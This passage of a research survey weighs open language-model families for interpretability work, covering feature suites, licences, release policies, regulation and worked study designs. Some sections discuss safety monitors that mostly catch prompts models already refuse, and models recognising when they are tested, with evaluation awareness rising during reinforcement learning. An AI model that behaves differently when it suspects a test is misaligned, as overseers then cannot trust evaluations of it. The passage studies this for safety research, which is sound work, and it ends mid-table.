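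Nanda also warned that the wrong chat template can make a model slightly worse without the researcher noticing, which is a risk with every model family. He suggested comparing the model's scores with official ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the template made a much larger difference.

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team were focusing their recommendations more on which settings to study than on which model families. They favoured reasoning models, real examples of deception or cheating in deployed models, and questions about whether models have goals or beliefs. They left out toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models deliberately trained to have some odd property, because findings about these might not generalise. They would still support such a project if it had a more convincing link to safety. Their advice counts against most of the Pythia models, but much less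 against Olmo 3 32B or K2 Horizon, which can reason at length and were trained for general use.

One commenter on the post objected to choosing research by its expected usefulness, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The team partly agreed. Its members disagree about how much undirected work to do and think some of the field should do it, but they expect researchers to do too much because it is enjoyable. If the commenter is right, the case for fully open models is stronger, since curiosity about how abilities form soon leads to questions about training.

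According to his profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, Neel Nanda now does less basic science and more work on explaining models' behaviour and monitoring deployed systems. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called boring but effective. Research on probes can use any capable model.

His default choice is now more outdated than his criteria. In an Interconnects newsletter that PodRocket reposted, Lambert wrote that Qwen had been the default open model at these sizes for years, but that Google's newer Gemma 4 models tied or beat Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models of the same size.

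### Which tools exist for which models

Researchers can probe, patch and steer most downloadable models with NNsight, a library from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues that is built on standard software for loading models. For models too large for a laboratory's own machines, the same group's NDIF service runs the experiment remotely. NDIF has hosted Llama 3.1 405B, but researchers can use it only for models its operators choose to host.

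Each sparse autoencoder works only for the model and layer it was trained on. Google and Alibaba have published large sets of them for their Gemma and Qwen models.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 3 at five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which are networks that imitate one part of a layer using sparse features, and tools that span several layers. According to the team's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every autoencoder for a base model has a counterpart tuned for the chat model. This makes the suite more relevant to deployed systems, since people mostly talk to chat models. Google DeepMind (2025) hopes researchers will use it to audit AI agents and find remedies for jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy.

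Alibaba's Qwen Team published *Qwen-Scope* in May 2026. It covers every layer of seven Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 models, and the layer counts in the release add up to 544 autoencoders. In one of the team's examples, a model answering an English prompt switched to Chinese. The team ranked the features by how strongly they were active on the faulty answer and found one for Chinese text near the top. Suppressing it kept the answer in English. The method replaces the activation h with h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and a negative α suppresses the feature.

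The Qwen Team trained Qwen-Scope's autoencoders on base models, except for Qwen3.5-27B, so anyone using them on another chat model has to check that they still reconstruct its activations well. The team also used Alibaba's own pretraining data, which outside researchers can't inspect. If Qwen-Scope has no feature for some concept, those researchers can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or the autoencoder saw too few examples of it.

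An older suite of sparse autoencoders, Llama Scope, covers every layer of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. No suite on this scale seems to exist for Olmo 3 or K2 Horizon. OlmoTrace finds long passages in an Olmo model's answers that also appear word for word in its training data. Outside researchers can't do this for Qwen or Llama, because their training data isn't public. K2 Horizon has little interpretability software of its own.

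| Models | Ready-made features | Training history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All layers, base and chat, plus transcoders | Undisclosed |
| Qwen 3 and 3.5, seven models up to 35B | All layers, mostly base models | Undisclosed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All layers, base model | Undisclosed |
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | No comparable suite | Data, code and checkpoints, with OlmoTrace for searching |
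| K2 Horizon, 0.9B to 375B | No comparable suite | Checkpoints, logs and code, with some later data to regenerate |

The lack of transcoders matters most for circuit tracing. To trace a circuit, researchers replace parts of the model with transcoders, run a prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The result is a graph of the steps between prompt and answer. The code is public, but it only works on models that have transcoders. The open-source library circuit-tracer launched in 2025 with support for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, announced in its *Gemma Scope 2* demonstration (2025) that it was adding circuit tracing for the Gemma 3 tools. It also hosts Qwen-Scope features for Qwen3.5-27B, but visitors can only look up existing examples, because the site doesn't run that model on new prompts.

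Training a full suite of autoencoders takes a lot of compute. For Qwen3-8B, each autoencoder in Qwen-Scope has two matrices of 4,096 by 65,536 numbers, or about 537 million parameters. A set covering all 36 layers has about 19 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model itself. K2 Horizon 7B has the same number of layers and the same width, but the Qwen autoencoders won't work on it, because nothing in training makes the same direction mean the same thing in both models. A team could train a matching set on K2 Horizon with the Qwen Team's settings and compare the two.

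A single study rarely needs the whole set of autoencoders. Bhalla and colleagues trained one autoencoder on one layer of a Llama model to study preference data, and a researcher could do the same on Olmo 3 7B. Autoencoders also may not be the best tool. Nanda's team made them a lower priority after a classifier built on autoencoder features mostly failed to generalise better than ordinary probes. Autoencoders also weren't better than simple steering at suppressing Sonnet's evaluation awareness. The team still think autoencoders are useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. A researcher with a definite hypothesis therefore loses little by choosing Olmo. One who wants to trace circuits, or to search a model without a hypothesis, will get started much faster on Gemma 3.

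### How tools concentrate research

Suppose a study takes four weeks on a model with ready-made features and eight weeks on a model without them, and building a suite of features takes 20 weeks. Ten teams sharing the suite would save 40 weeks in total. But a team building it alone would spend 20 weeks to save four, so it picks the model that already has one. Its findings then make that model a little easier to study for the next team, which can start from a known feature and compare its work with a published result.

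Outside researchers have also built tools for model families that already had some. *REINS-SAE*, which accompanies a 2026 conference paper on making models refuse more reliably, is a set of autoencoders for Qwen 3.5 models, including a 4B size that Qwen-Scope lacks. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer model. It was built for a project to help a smaller model draft text and trained only on code, so it may represent other subjects poorly. Google and Alibaba paid for the first suites for their own reasons, but these projects show that outsiders can build suites too, and so could build one for Olmo.

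When many groups study one model, they can check each other's results and build on them, as biologists do with fruit flies. Nanda's team also see an advantage in less-explored settings, which offer more easy discoveries.

Interpretability tools lag behind model releases, which is a drawback for researchers who care about deployed systems. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3, but Google has since released Gemma 4. Qwen-Scope covers models only up to Qwen 3.5, and Alibaba has since released Qwen 3.8. A researcher who chooses a model for its tools may therefore study one that companies are already replacing, and may still need to argue that the findings carry over to its successor.

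### Whether findings transfer between families

Concentrating research on a few models would do little harm if all language models worked in much the same way inside. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) offers some evidence that they do. The study paired features from different models whose activations were correlated, such as two features that are both active on legal text. It then compared how the directions for the paired features are arranged in each model, and found similar arrangements across a range of models. Arrangements count as similar if a transformation could turn one set of directions into the other, even if the directions themselves differ.

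This suggests that a concept found in Qwen probably has some counterpart in Llama. Showing that both models use the concept in the same way would require interventions in each. As in other comparisons between model families, the similarity could also come from shared training text.

Ai2 designed its OlmPool experiments to separate the effects of data and architecture on a model's ability to handle long documents. Developers usually pretrain a model on short passages, then extend it to long ones with further training. Most published methods for this step come from work on Llama, and Llama 3 is unusually easy to extend. Since Meta hasn't disclosed Llama 3's training data, it was unclear whether the data or the architecture was responsible.

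Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data in the same order, varying the architecture. They gave each one 140 billion tokens of pretraining and then 10 billion tokens of long documents. They tested four design choices:

- QK normalisation, which rescales the numbers that an attention head compares when deciding where to look;
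- grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their parameters to save memory;
- sliding-window attention, in which three layers in four see only the nearest 4,096 tokens;
- pretraining on passages of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192.

Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention but not QK normalisation or sliding windows. Qwen 3 uses grouped-query attention and QK normalisation, Olmo 3 uses QK normalisation and sliding windows, and Gemma 3 uses all three, according to Ai2's *OlmPool* (2026).

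Scores on a long-document benchmark ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Most of the choices lowered the score only slightly by themselves. Sliding windows, for example, lowered it by about 1 point in a model without grouped-query attention, but by about 9 points in models with it. The number of the four choices a model made predicted its score (R² = 0.67, or 0.61 when predicting a model left out of the fit) better than a regression that treated the choices separately. Ordinary benchmarks predicted the scores poorly (R² = 0.17). The model with Llama 3's architecture was among the best, though several others scored higher, so the architecture probably explains most of Llama's advantage.

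Many language models develop attention sinks, early tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever the text is about. Bertsch and colleagues measured the share of attention going to the first 100 tokens and found that models with QK normalisation had much weaker sinks. Stronger sinks correlated with better long-document scores (R² = 0.38). A researcher who studied only Llama could have mistaken strong sinks for a general feature of language models, but they depend partly on QK normalisation, which Qwen 3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 use and Llama does not.

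The evidence on retrieval is less clear. Models with QK normalisation paid less attention to a target sentence hidden in a long document, but this was at most slightly related to their scores. The team also looked for retrieval heads, attention heads that fetch information from earlier in the text, and found very little sign of them in any model. *Cracks in the Foundation* suggests that the models may be too weak, the usual problem with small training runs. The experiment had a large budget of roughly 170,000 GPU hours, but each model trained on far less text than Olmo 3 or Qwen 3. In a longer run, the gap between two of the architectures lasted to 2 trillion tokens, but neither was Qwen's.

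OlmPool also shows how researchers can use fully open work to answer a question about a weight-only model. Meta had published Llama 3's design, so Bertsch and colleagues could copy it and train the copy on known data. Without access to Meta's corpus, they learned why Llama is easy to extend. The result is about the architecture, so it can't show what Meta's data contributed to Llama's other behaviour.

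If differences this small affect what happens inside a model, larger ones call for more caution. Olmicro's layers are mostly recurrent, whereas Llama 3 and Qwen 3 use attention in every layer. A researcher who traces a mechanism through the recurrent layers should test for it in an all-attention model before applying the result to most deployed assistants. This difference may shrink, because some newer families, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3, also combine recurrent and attention layers.

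## How developers' release decisions limit the choice

Researchers can choose only among the models and files that developers publish. Developers decide what to publish for commercial, legal and sometimes political reasons, and they can change those decisions at short notice.

### Why companies publish weights but withhold data

Giving away weights costs a company little if it makes its money elsewhere. In an open letter in July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue. Alibaba rents out computing power, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run Qwen on their own machines still need cloud computing for heavier work, according to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026). By January 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times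 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers had built 113,000 variants of them.

Publishing the training data would bring in few extra customers and help competitors. Published weights reveal a model's architecture, which is how the K2 Team could give its own 7B model nearly the same shape as Qwen3-8B. They don't reveal which text Alibaba chose or how it filtered and mixed it, and a rival would learn most from that. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, a closed model, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for not describing the data.

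Copyright gives companies a separate reason not to disclose their training data. In February 2023, Meta's paper on the first Llama listed its training data, including Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a file-sharing site. That July, Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta, and their complaint cited the list. Llama 2 came out less than two weeks later, and its paper described the data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. That paper must have been nearly finished when the suit was filed, so the suit alone can't explain the change. But in 2024 Lambert, an informed outsider, wrote in Interconnects that people largely accepted litigation over Books3 as the reason Meta and Mistral withheld their pretraining data.

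In June 2025, Meta defeated the main claim in a copyright suit brought by authors. The judge found its training to be fair use because the authors had not shown that it harmed the market for their books, but he added that others with better evidence might win. In the same week, another judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought and scanned but had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Since so much depends on how a company got its copies, publishing a detailed list of sources can give plaintiffs evidence. To show how unsettled the law is, *Open and Shut* says that scanning a paper book for training counts as fair use, while using the same text from an ebook breaks the ebook's licence.

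A developer that publishes its corpus takes a further risk, because it distributes copies of the text. The site that hosted Books3 removed it in August 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Books3 is part of the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, so the same complaint threatens public access to Pythia's exact training text. EleutherAI has since helped assemble the Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text, and trained two 7B models on it.

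Fully open developers can also measure how much disputed data improve a model. Lambert suggested that Ai2 could add Books3 to Olmo's training mix, report the improvement, and keep that version of the model private. Courts and policymakers could then debate a figure that companies defending lawsuits have little reason to produce.

### What the licences allow

A licence rarely stops researchers from probing or patching a model in private, but it matters more when they want to publish a modified copy or train another model on the outputs. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, permits both. Alibaba uses it for many Qwen models, and IFM uses it for K2 Horizon's models and code, according to the UAE's state news agency, WAM (2026).

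Meta's own licence for Llama requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, and early versions forbade using Llama's outputs to improve other language models. All Llama 4 models are multimodal, and their licence grants no rights in multimodal models to people who live in the European Union or companies based there. A researcher living in Paris may therefore study Llama 3.1 but has no licence for Llama 4. Lambert noted that even a developer who reused only Llama 2's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, would have to adopt Meta's licence for their whole model.

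Fully open releases can have conditions too. Ai2 published the first Olmo models and code under Apache 2.0 but released the training data under a separate licence. One reader of Lambert's announcement pointed out that downloading the data required agreeing to a form.

### Llama and Qwen at the end of 2026

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception. It previewed a larger model, Behemoth, but never released it, and published no language models for the next year, according to Williams's *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (2026). Llama 3 was still popular with researchers. Meta's next model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026), called it the successor to Llama 4 and a break with Meta's earlier preference for open access.

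A researcher choosing a model now should treat Llama as a finished family, although Meta doesn't seem to have announced an end to it. After Muse Spark 1.3 came out, Llama 4 was still the newest version, and the list of models in Meta's October announcement includes only Muse. Meta's developer site did still list Llama 3 and Llama 4 next to the Muse models after that release.

Alibaba has changed its policy on releasing weights more than once. Jordamøn dates the turn away from open weights to September 2025, when Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max only through its paid service, and counts several closed releases after it. In July 2026, Alibaba promised to release the weights of its new flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (The Indian Express, 2026). Artificial Analysis lists a Qwen 3.8 model of the same size, 2.4 trillion parameters, among open-weight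 models, so Alibaba seems to have kept the promise. In November, it launched the next flagship, Qwen4-Max, without open weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with "earlier Qwen flagships", which is accurate for Qwen3.8-Max but not for Qwen3-Max.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Published, under Meta's Llama licence |
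| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Withheld |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Withheld at launch |
| July 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Promised at launch, apparently published later |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30B | Published, Apache 2.0 |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash | Published |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816B | Published, with limits on commercial use |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max, 2.4T | Withheld |
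| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Published, Apache 2.0 |

Neither company has published the training data for any of these models.

Alibaba's stated policy in spring 2026 was to keep releasing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and to charge for the most capable ones. Jordamøn connects this policy to Alibaba's target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Security concerns may also have contributed to the decision not to release Qwen4-Max's weights. The Bloomberg report *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, published in The Straits Times, says that Alibaba strengthened the model's safeguards after incidents that raised concern about open-weight models and cyberattacks. It doesn't give this as the reason for withholding the weights.

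TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) quotes Alibaba's promise of smaller open-weight Qwen 4 models "soon". merve and Yakefu (2026), in *Welcome Qwen 4*, announced the open release on 4 December. Qwen's page for Qwen4-35B-A3B lists 57 billion parameters, although the name indicates 35 billion, with 3 billion active per token, so anyone comparing it with other models by size should check the configuration file first.

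These decisions make Qwen's wide use a weaker reason to choose it. Alibaba's own apps now offer Qwen4-Max, which activates 71 billion parameters per token. Outsiders can study the small related model, but they can't check whether a mechanism found there exists in Qwen4-Max. Alibaba also says that it removed data meant to build attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training, while keeping data for defensive work. Outsiders can test whether the model refuses to help with an attack or does it badly, but without the data or the weights they can't tell whether the removal caused either result.

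Meta's open models also differ from its hosted ones. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the open version received additional safety post-training because outsiders can modify open weights. A study of how Muse Spark Open refuses requests may therefore describe the effects of training that the hosted model never had. Meta also advertises that the model runs on two desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its 816 billion parameters would need about 1.6 terabytes, so the desktop version must be compressed, and its activations may differ from those of the full model.

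Muse Glimmer is a more practical successor to the mid-sized Llama models because it is dense and, at 30 billion parameters, manageable in a university laboratory. According to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta trained it on the outputs of a much larger model, with a mix of synthetic and human-written text in more than 100 languages. Some of its behavior may therefore come from a model that outsiders can't inspect.

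Companies also miss their own release dates. In August, Meta promised to open Muse Spark within a few weeks, according to a summary of Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), but it took until mid-October. K2 Horizon's data were also late. A study plan should rely only on files that someone on the team has already downloaded.

### Who pays for fully open models

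Training a large model costs millions of dollars, and an organisation that gives everything away can't easily earn the money back. Fully open models therefore depend on governments, universities, philanthropy and companies that profit from other people's AI work.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in 2014. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million and the chip maker Nvidia $77 million to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. The National Science Foundation wants American scientists to have models they can inspect and adapt. Nvidia gains when more groups train models because it sells the chips they use. Ai2 writes that it is "not here to make profits" and wants the benefits of AI to be widely shared. As evidence that openness works, it cites outside studies of Olmo, including the Goodfire research on lost refusals, a study of gaps in medical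 knowledge and one on the reuse of human-written text.

IFM belongs to MBZUAI, a university that the UAE government founded. Eric Xing, who leads both, told Reuters that he wanted K2 Horizon to be a reference point for a truly open release and to show policymakers that open models can perform competitively. Reuters described the launch as part of the UAE's effort to become a global AI hub. A government seeking national prestige can fund a 375B model, which few grant programmes could, but it also favours releases that do well on benchmarks and make the news.

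ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 in 8B and 70B versions. To respect data owners, they excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even text collected before the owner objected. They also left some tokens out when computing the training error, which makes it harder for the model to recite long passages. As a result, the completion test for contamination would probably give Apertus a low score even on text it had seen. The training data are public, so searching them directly is a better test.

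Marin, a project that began at Stanford in 2025, runs on computing time from Google. Its team posts experiments as they happen, including the failures, so outsiders can see which training recipes it tried and dropped. Hugging Face published its recipe for SmolLM3. The company benefits when more people know how to build models, because most of them share their models on its site.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists 23 model families and marks 21 as having downloadable weights. Only a handful of those, including Pythia, Olmo, Apertus and LLM360's K2, come with public training data. If two or three funders withdrew, most releases of fully open models of any useful size would stop.

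About a thousand researchers built BLOOM in a year-long collaboration and trained it on a French public supercomputer. The collaboration ended soon after the model's release in 2022, and it produced no later model of comparable size. None of today's funders pays mainly for interpretability, which may partly explain why developers rarely repeat a training run with different seeds, since doing so costs several times as much without producing a better model.

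### What happens when a family ends

A finding about Llama 3.1 8B stays true after Meta stops developing Llama, but it becomes less relevant as companies switch to other models. There will also be no Llama 5 for researchers to check for the same mechanism. Llama Scope's autoencoders don't carry over to Muse Glimmer, so researchers who move to that model need new ones.

Someone also has to preserve the model files. Stoltz and colleagues note that the main sites for sharing models all belong to commercial companies, and name Codeberg and Zenodo as possible non-profit alternatives. Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN, accepts 50 gigabytes per record by default, which is enough for an 8B model at two bytes per parameter but slightly too little for a 27B one. Apache 2.0 lets anyone deposit a copy, but researchers have to check the terms of a custom licence.

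A fully open family is easier to continue after its developer stops. EleutherAI never released a larger Pythia, but its public data and code made the PolyPythias runs possible, and these supplied the extra seeds for Trott's study. Nobody outside Meta could do the same for Llama 3. If Ai2 lost its funding, another group with enough computing power could still retrain Olmo 3, vary its data or branch from one of its checkpoints.

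### Whether choosing weight-only models rewards secrecy

Some researchers feel that they shouldn't reward companies for withholding data. Ready-made autoencoders already draw researchers to Qwen and Gemma, so Alibaba and Google learn about their models from outside research, including safety research, without disclosing any training text. Ai2 does the extra work of publishing its data but attracts fewer studies. If researchers treat the two kinds of release as equally good, companies have no reason to release more than weights.

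The usual reply is that researchers are too few to affect developers' release decisions. If 5,000 interpretability researchers had each downloaded Qwen models 100 times, they would account for 0.05% of the models' first billion downloads. Companies mostly cite revenue, rivals and the law as reasons for their decisions. Llama's recent history also supports the reply. Although Llama 3 was a favourite with researchers, Meta let the family lapse after Llama 4 and at first withheld the weights of its successor, Muse Spark.

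Companies do value research to some extent, though. Meta's October announcement describes open-weight releases as "part of how safety work advances across the field". Google and Alibaba used a lot of computing power to train autoencoders that bring them no direct income. So attention from researchers may encourage companies to publish weights and tools. There is no sign that it has ever persuaded a large company to publish its pretraining data, and a boycott by researchers would be unlikely to succeed when publishing that data could lead to a lawsuit.

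Researchers have much more influence over fully open developers than over weight-only ones. Ai2 justifies its work by citing what outsiders have discovered with it, and its public grant exists to support science. Twenty more good studies of Olmo would have little effect on Alibaba, but they could help Ai2 a lot when it next applies for funding. The best argument for choosing Olmo is therefore that doing so helps keep it going, whatever Alibaba does.

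That is a good reason to choose Olmo when two models suit a study about equally well, but not to study a behaviour in a model that barely shows it or to double the length of a doctoral student's project. Stoltz and colleagues recommend that social scientists start with small, open models because others can then replicate the work, and that advice holds whether or not researchers' choices influence companies.

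### Rules on open weights and open data

Regulators could give companies a stronger reason to publish data than researchers can. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

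The Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, but need not publish the training data. The copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory for everyone because, according to the Act's preamble, an open-source release may reveal little about the training data.

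The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For the largest K2 Horizon model, that is 6 × 23 billion × 17.3 trillion, or about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. This estimate excludes reinforcement learning.

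In practice, the licence determines who benefits from the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial licence. Llama's licence does not qualify, and Muse Spark Open's "limited commercial terms" probably do not either. Qwen4-35B-A3B and Olmo 3 can both qualify because they use Apache 2.0, although only Olmo 3's training data is public. The exemption saves Alibaba more work, because Ai2 already publishes most of the documentation it would otherwise have to prepare. The exemption gives developers no incentive to disclose training data.

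The compulsory summary helps researchers a little. Under the Commission's template, developers name their main public datasets and list the most heavily used web domains, generally the top 10% by volume of text. A researcher could learn that a model trained on a website of competition problems, but couldn't search for a particular problem or count how often a fact appeared. Developers of models released before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 and the first Qwen 3 models, have until August 2027 to comply.

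American proposals have mostly concerned who may use or copy models. A January 2025 US export rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones. The government withdrew it that May. Also in January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China. Read literally, it could have made downloading Qwen an offence. In 2026, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied Washington for help against Chinese open-weight models and large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs). According to *Open and Shut*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a ban on "industrial-scale distillation" but not on open-weight models. Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models and argues that the United States should instead ease its own restrictions on training data.

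A ban on Chinese models would remove most of the strongest weight-only models, including Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, from American laboratories. A broad ban on distillation could also hurt fully open models. Ai2 disclosed in its documentation that it used text from Qwen and GPT-4 to train Olmo, so a regulator or rival could easily find the evidence. The same practice would be much harder to detect at a company that published only its weights.

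## Three worked choices and what to report

Teams can save work by checking the claim first, then the model's ability, then its training data, and finally its relevance and tools. For example, a team whose claim needs training data can rule out Qwen without measuring its abilities.

### A warning system for a product built on Qwen

Suppose a company has fine-tuned Qwen3-8B into a customer-service assistant and wants a warning when the assistant is about to help with a harmful request. The claim to test is that a probe on the assistant's activations can give that warning. The claim fails if the probe misses such cases in new requests, and checking this requires only the final weights. Those weights must come from the company's fine-tuned model, since fine-tuning may have changed what the assistant refuses.

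The company could train a first probe on the public Qwen3-8B, but it has to set the alarm threshold on its own conversations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes for harmful requests that were trained on base models from four families and applied to two kinds of successor, a distilled reasoning model and a chat model. The relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees, yet the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as before. However, a threshold set on one dataset didn't carry over to another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

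A probe can also learn to detect harmful requests without learning which of them the assistant will answer. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), researchers ran 647 harmful prompts eight times each on Gemma 4 31B and repeated the main tests on Qwen3-32B. They counted a prompt as answered if any of the eight responses complied. The monitors, which included probes, mostly caught prompts that the model refused anyway. The company should report the share of answered requests that its probe catches separately from the share of refused ones. It should also sample more than eight responses per request where it can. If the assistant complies with a request one time in ten, all eight responses will be refusals 43% of the time, and the request will be wrongly counted as refused.

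Alibaba may have used public sets of harmful prompts in Qwen's safety training, and outsiders can't check. The company building the product should therefore write new requests in the style of its own customers. It should include long conversations, because in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. According to the same paper, probes are attractive for a product because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway, whereas having a second language model of similar ability read every conversation could double the cost.

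When harmful conversations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the probe catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 conversations.

The company should choose its own copy of Qwen3-8B over Olmo 3 7B, because Olmo's public preference data would not help set an alarm for a different model. It should switch to Olmo if the probe catches harmful requests the model refuses but does no better than chance on those it answers, and more examples don't help. The company would then have no working detector to tune and would need to find out why the model complies, which is easier to study with Olmo's checkpoints from before and after preference training. The strongest claim the Qwen study could support is: "In this version of the assistant,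 a linear probe caught X% of the held-out harmful requests that the assistant answered, and flagged Y% of ordinary conversations."

### Whether a fact's frequency affects how a model stores it

Merullo and colleagues found only a correlation between frequency and linear storage. To show that frequency affects storage, a team has to vary the frequency and retrain the model, which requires a fully open model that it has enough compute to train several times.

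Olmicro 275M fits. Ai2 says that pretraining it takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, or roughly 190 GPU-hours. The 2.7B model takes about a week on 16 such machines, or 21,500 GPU-hours. The team could invent 200 facts, such as which instruments fictional musicians play, and randomly assign 50 each to appear 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times in the pretraining text. At 100 tokens per passage, this adds about 56 million tokens, or 0.013% of the model's 423 billion. Since the facts are invented, the model can't have learned them anywhere else. Random assignment also removes other differences between common and rare facts. Three runs, each with a new seed and assignment, would take under 600 GPU-hours.

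The team still has to decide whether a fact that appears 10,000 times is in 10,000 different sentences or in ten sentences repeated many times, because variety could matter as much as frequency.

The model may be too small. The 1B Olmo model in Merullo and colleagues' study needed about 4,000 mentions to store facts linearly, four times as many as the 7B model. A 275M model might need more than 10,000, in which case the experiment would show nothing. So before training anything, the team should test the released 275M model on real facts that appear very often in its data. If it can't recall them or stores none of them linearly, the team should switch to a larger Olmicro. The team could also add the invented facts while continuing to train an Olmo 2 model from a released checkpoint, though all such runs would share their early training.

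Comparing the invented facts with real ones requires counting how often the real ones appear in the training data. People and places have several names, so *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often any name for an entity appears from how often one particular name does. It counts names in the whole Pile for Pythia but only in a random 10% of documents for Olmo 2, and it drops names with a count of zero, since a zero may only mean that the matching software failed. A fact that appears in ten documents has about a 35% chance of being absent from a 10% sample, so sampling can miss the rarest facts, which matter most for finding a threshold.

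Another reason to train the model rather than rely on published checkpoints is that a behavior may appear before the first checkpoint. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a link between frequency and correct recall early in Olmo's training, and the link grew stronger over the six checkpoints. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines questions such as which of two countries is larger. Olmo 2 1B at first relied on how common the names were to answer them. The first public checkpoint came after about 3 billion tokens, so the researchers reran the first 1,000 training steps. Seven of the nine tasks showed this reliance on frequency within 200 steps. The 1B model does badly on the other two even after full training.

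The rejected alternative is to use Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B, which can recall far more facts, and to substitute counts from a public corpus because their training data is undisclosed. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) tests whether counts from Dolma, Ai2's public corpus, can serve this purpose, and acknowledges that nobody knows how far Dolma overlaps with those models' data. Even if the counts matched perfectly, the team could show only a correlation, because it can't change what Meta or Alibaba trained on. The switch would be justified only if the team changed its question. If no Olmicro or Olmo model the team can afford to train stores facts linearly, the team could drop the causal question and study how a stronger model stores facts, whatever their frequency.

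The strongest claim the Olmicro experiment can support is "In three runs of Olmicro 275M, the model stored invented facts linearly more often when they appeared 10,000 times than when they appeared 100 times." A claim about language models in general would need tests on at least a second size and a second architecture, since most of Olmicro's layers are recurrent.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to recognise a test

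To study this question, the team needs checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning stage and a model that can suspect it is being tested and reason about that. Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B Think, a reasoning model, meets both requirements. The team also has to decide what counts as recognising a test. The model might mention the possibility in its written reasoning, or its activations might differ between test prompts and ordinary ones even if it never mentions a test.

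In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave Olmo checkpoints 444 harmful requests from five safety benchmarks, sampled eight answers to each, and had a language model judge whether the reasoning mentioned that the request might be a test. At the end of pretraining, about 1% of answers did. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate substantially, and preference training cut it sharply. Reinforcement learning raised it again between steps 50 and 2,300, by about half on average and by at least double on the benchmark with the most realistic requests.

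Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, with three answers per prompt. Their judge scored the following shares of answers above zero.

| Training stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
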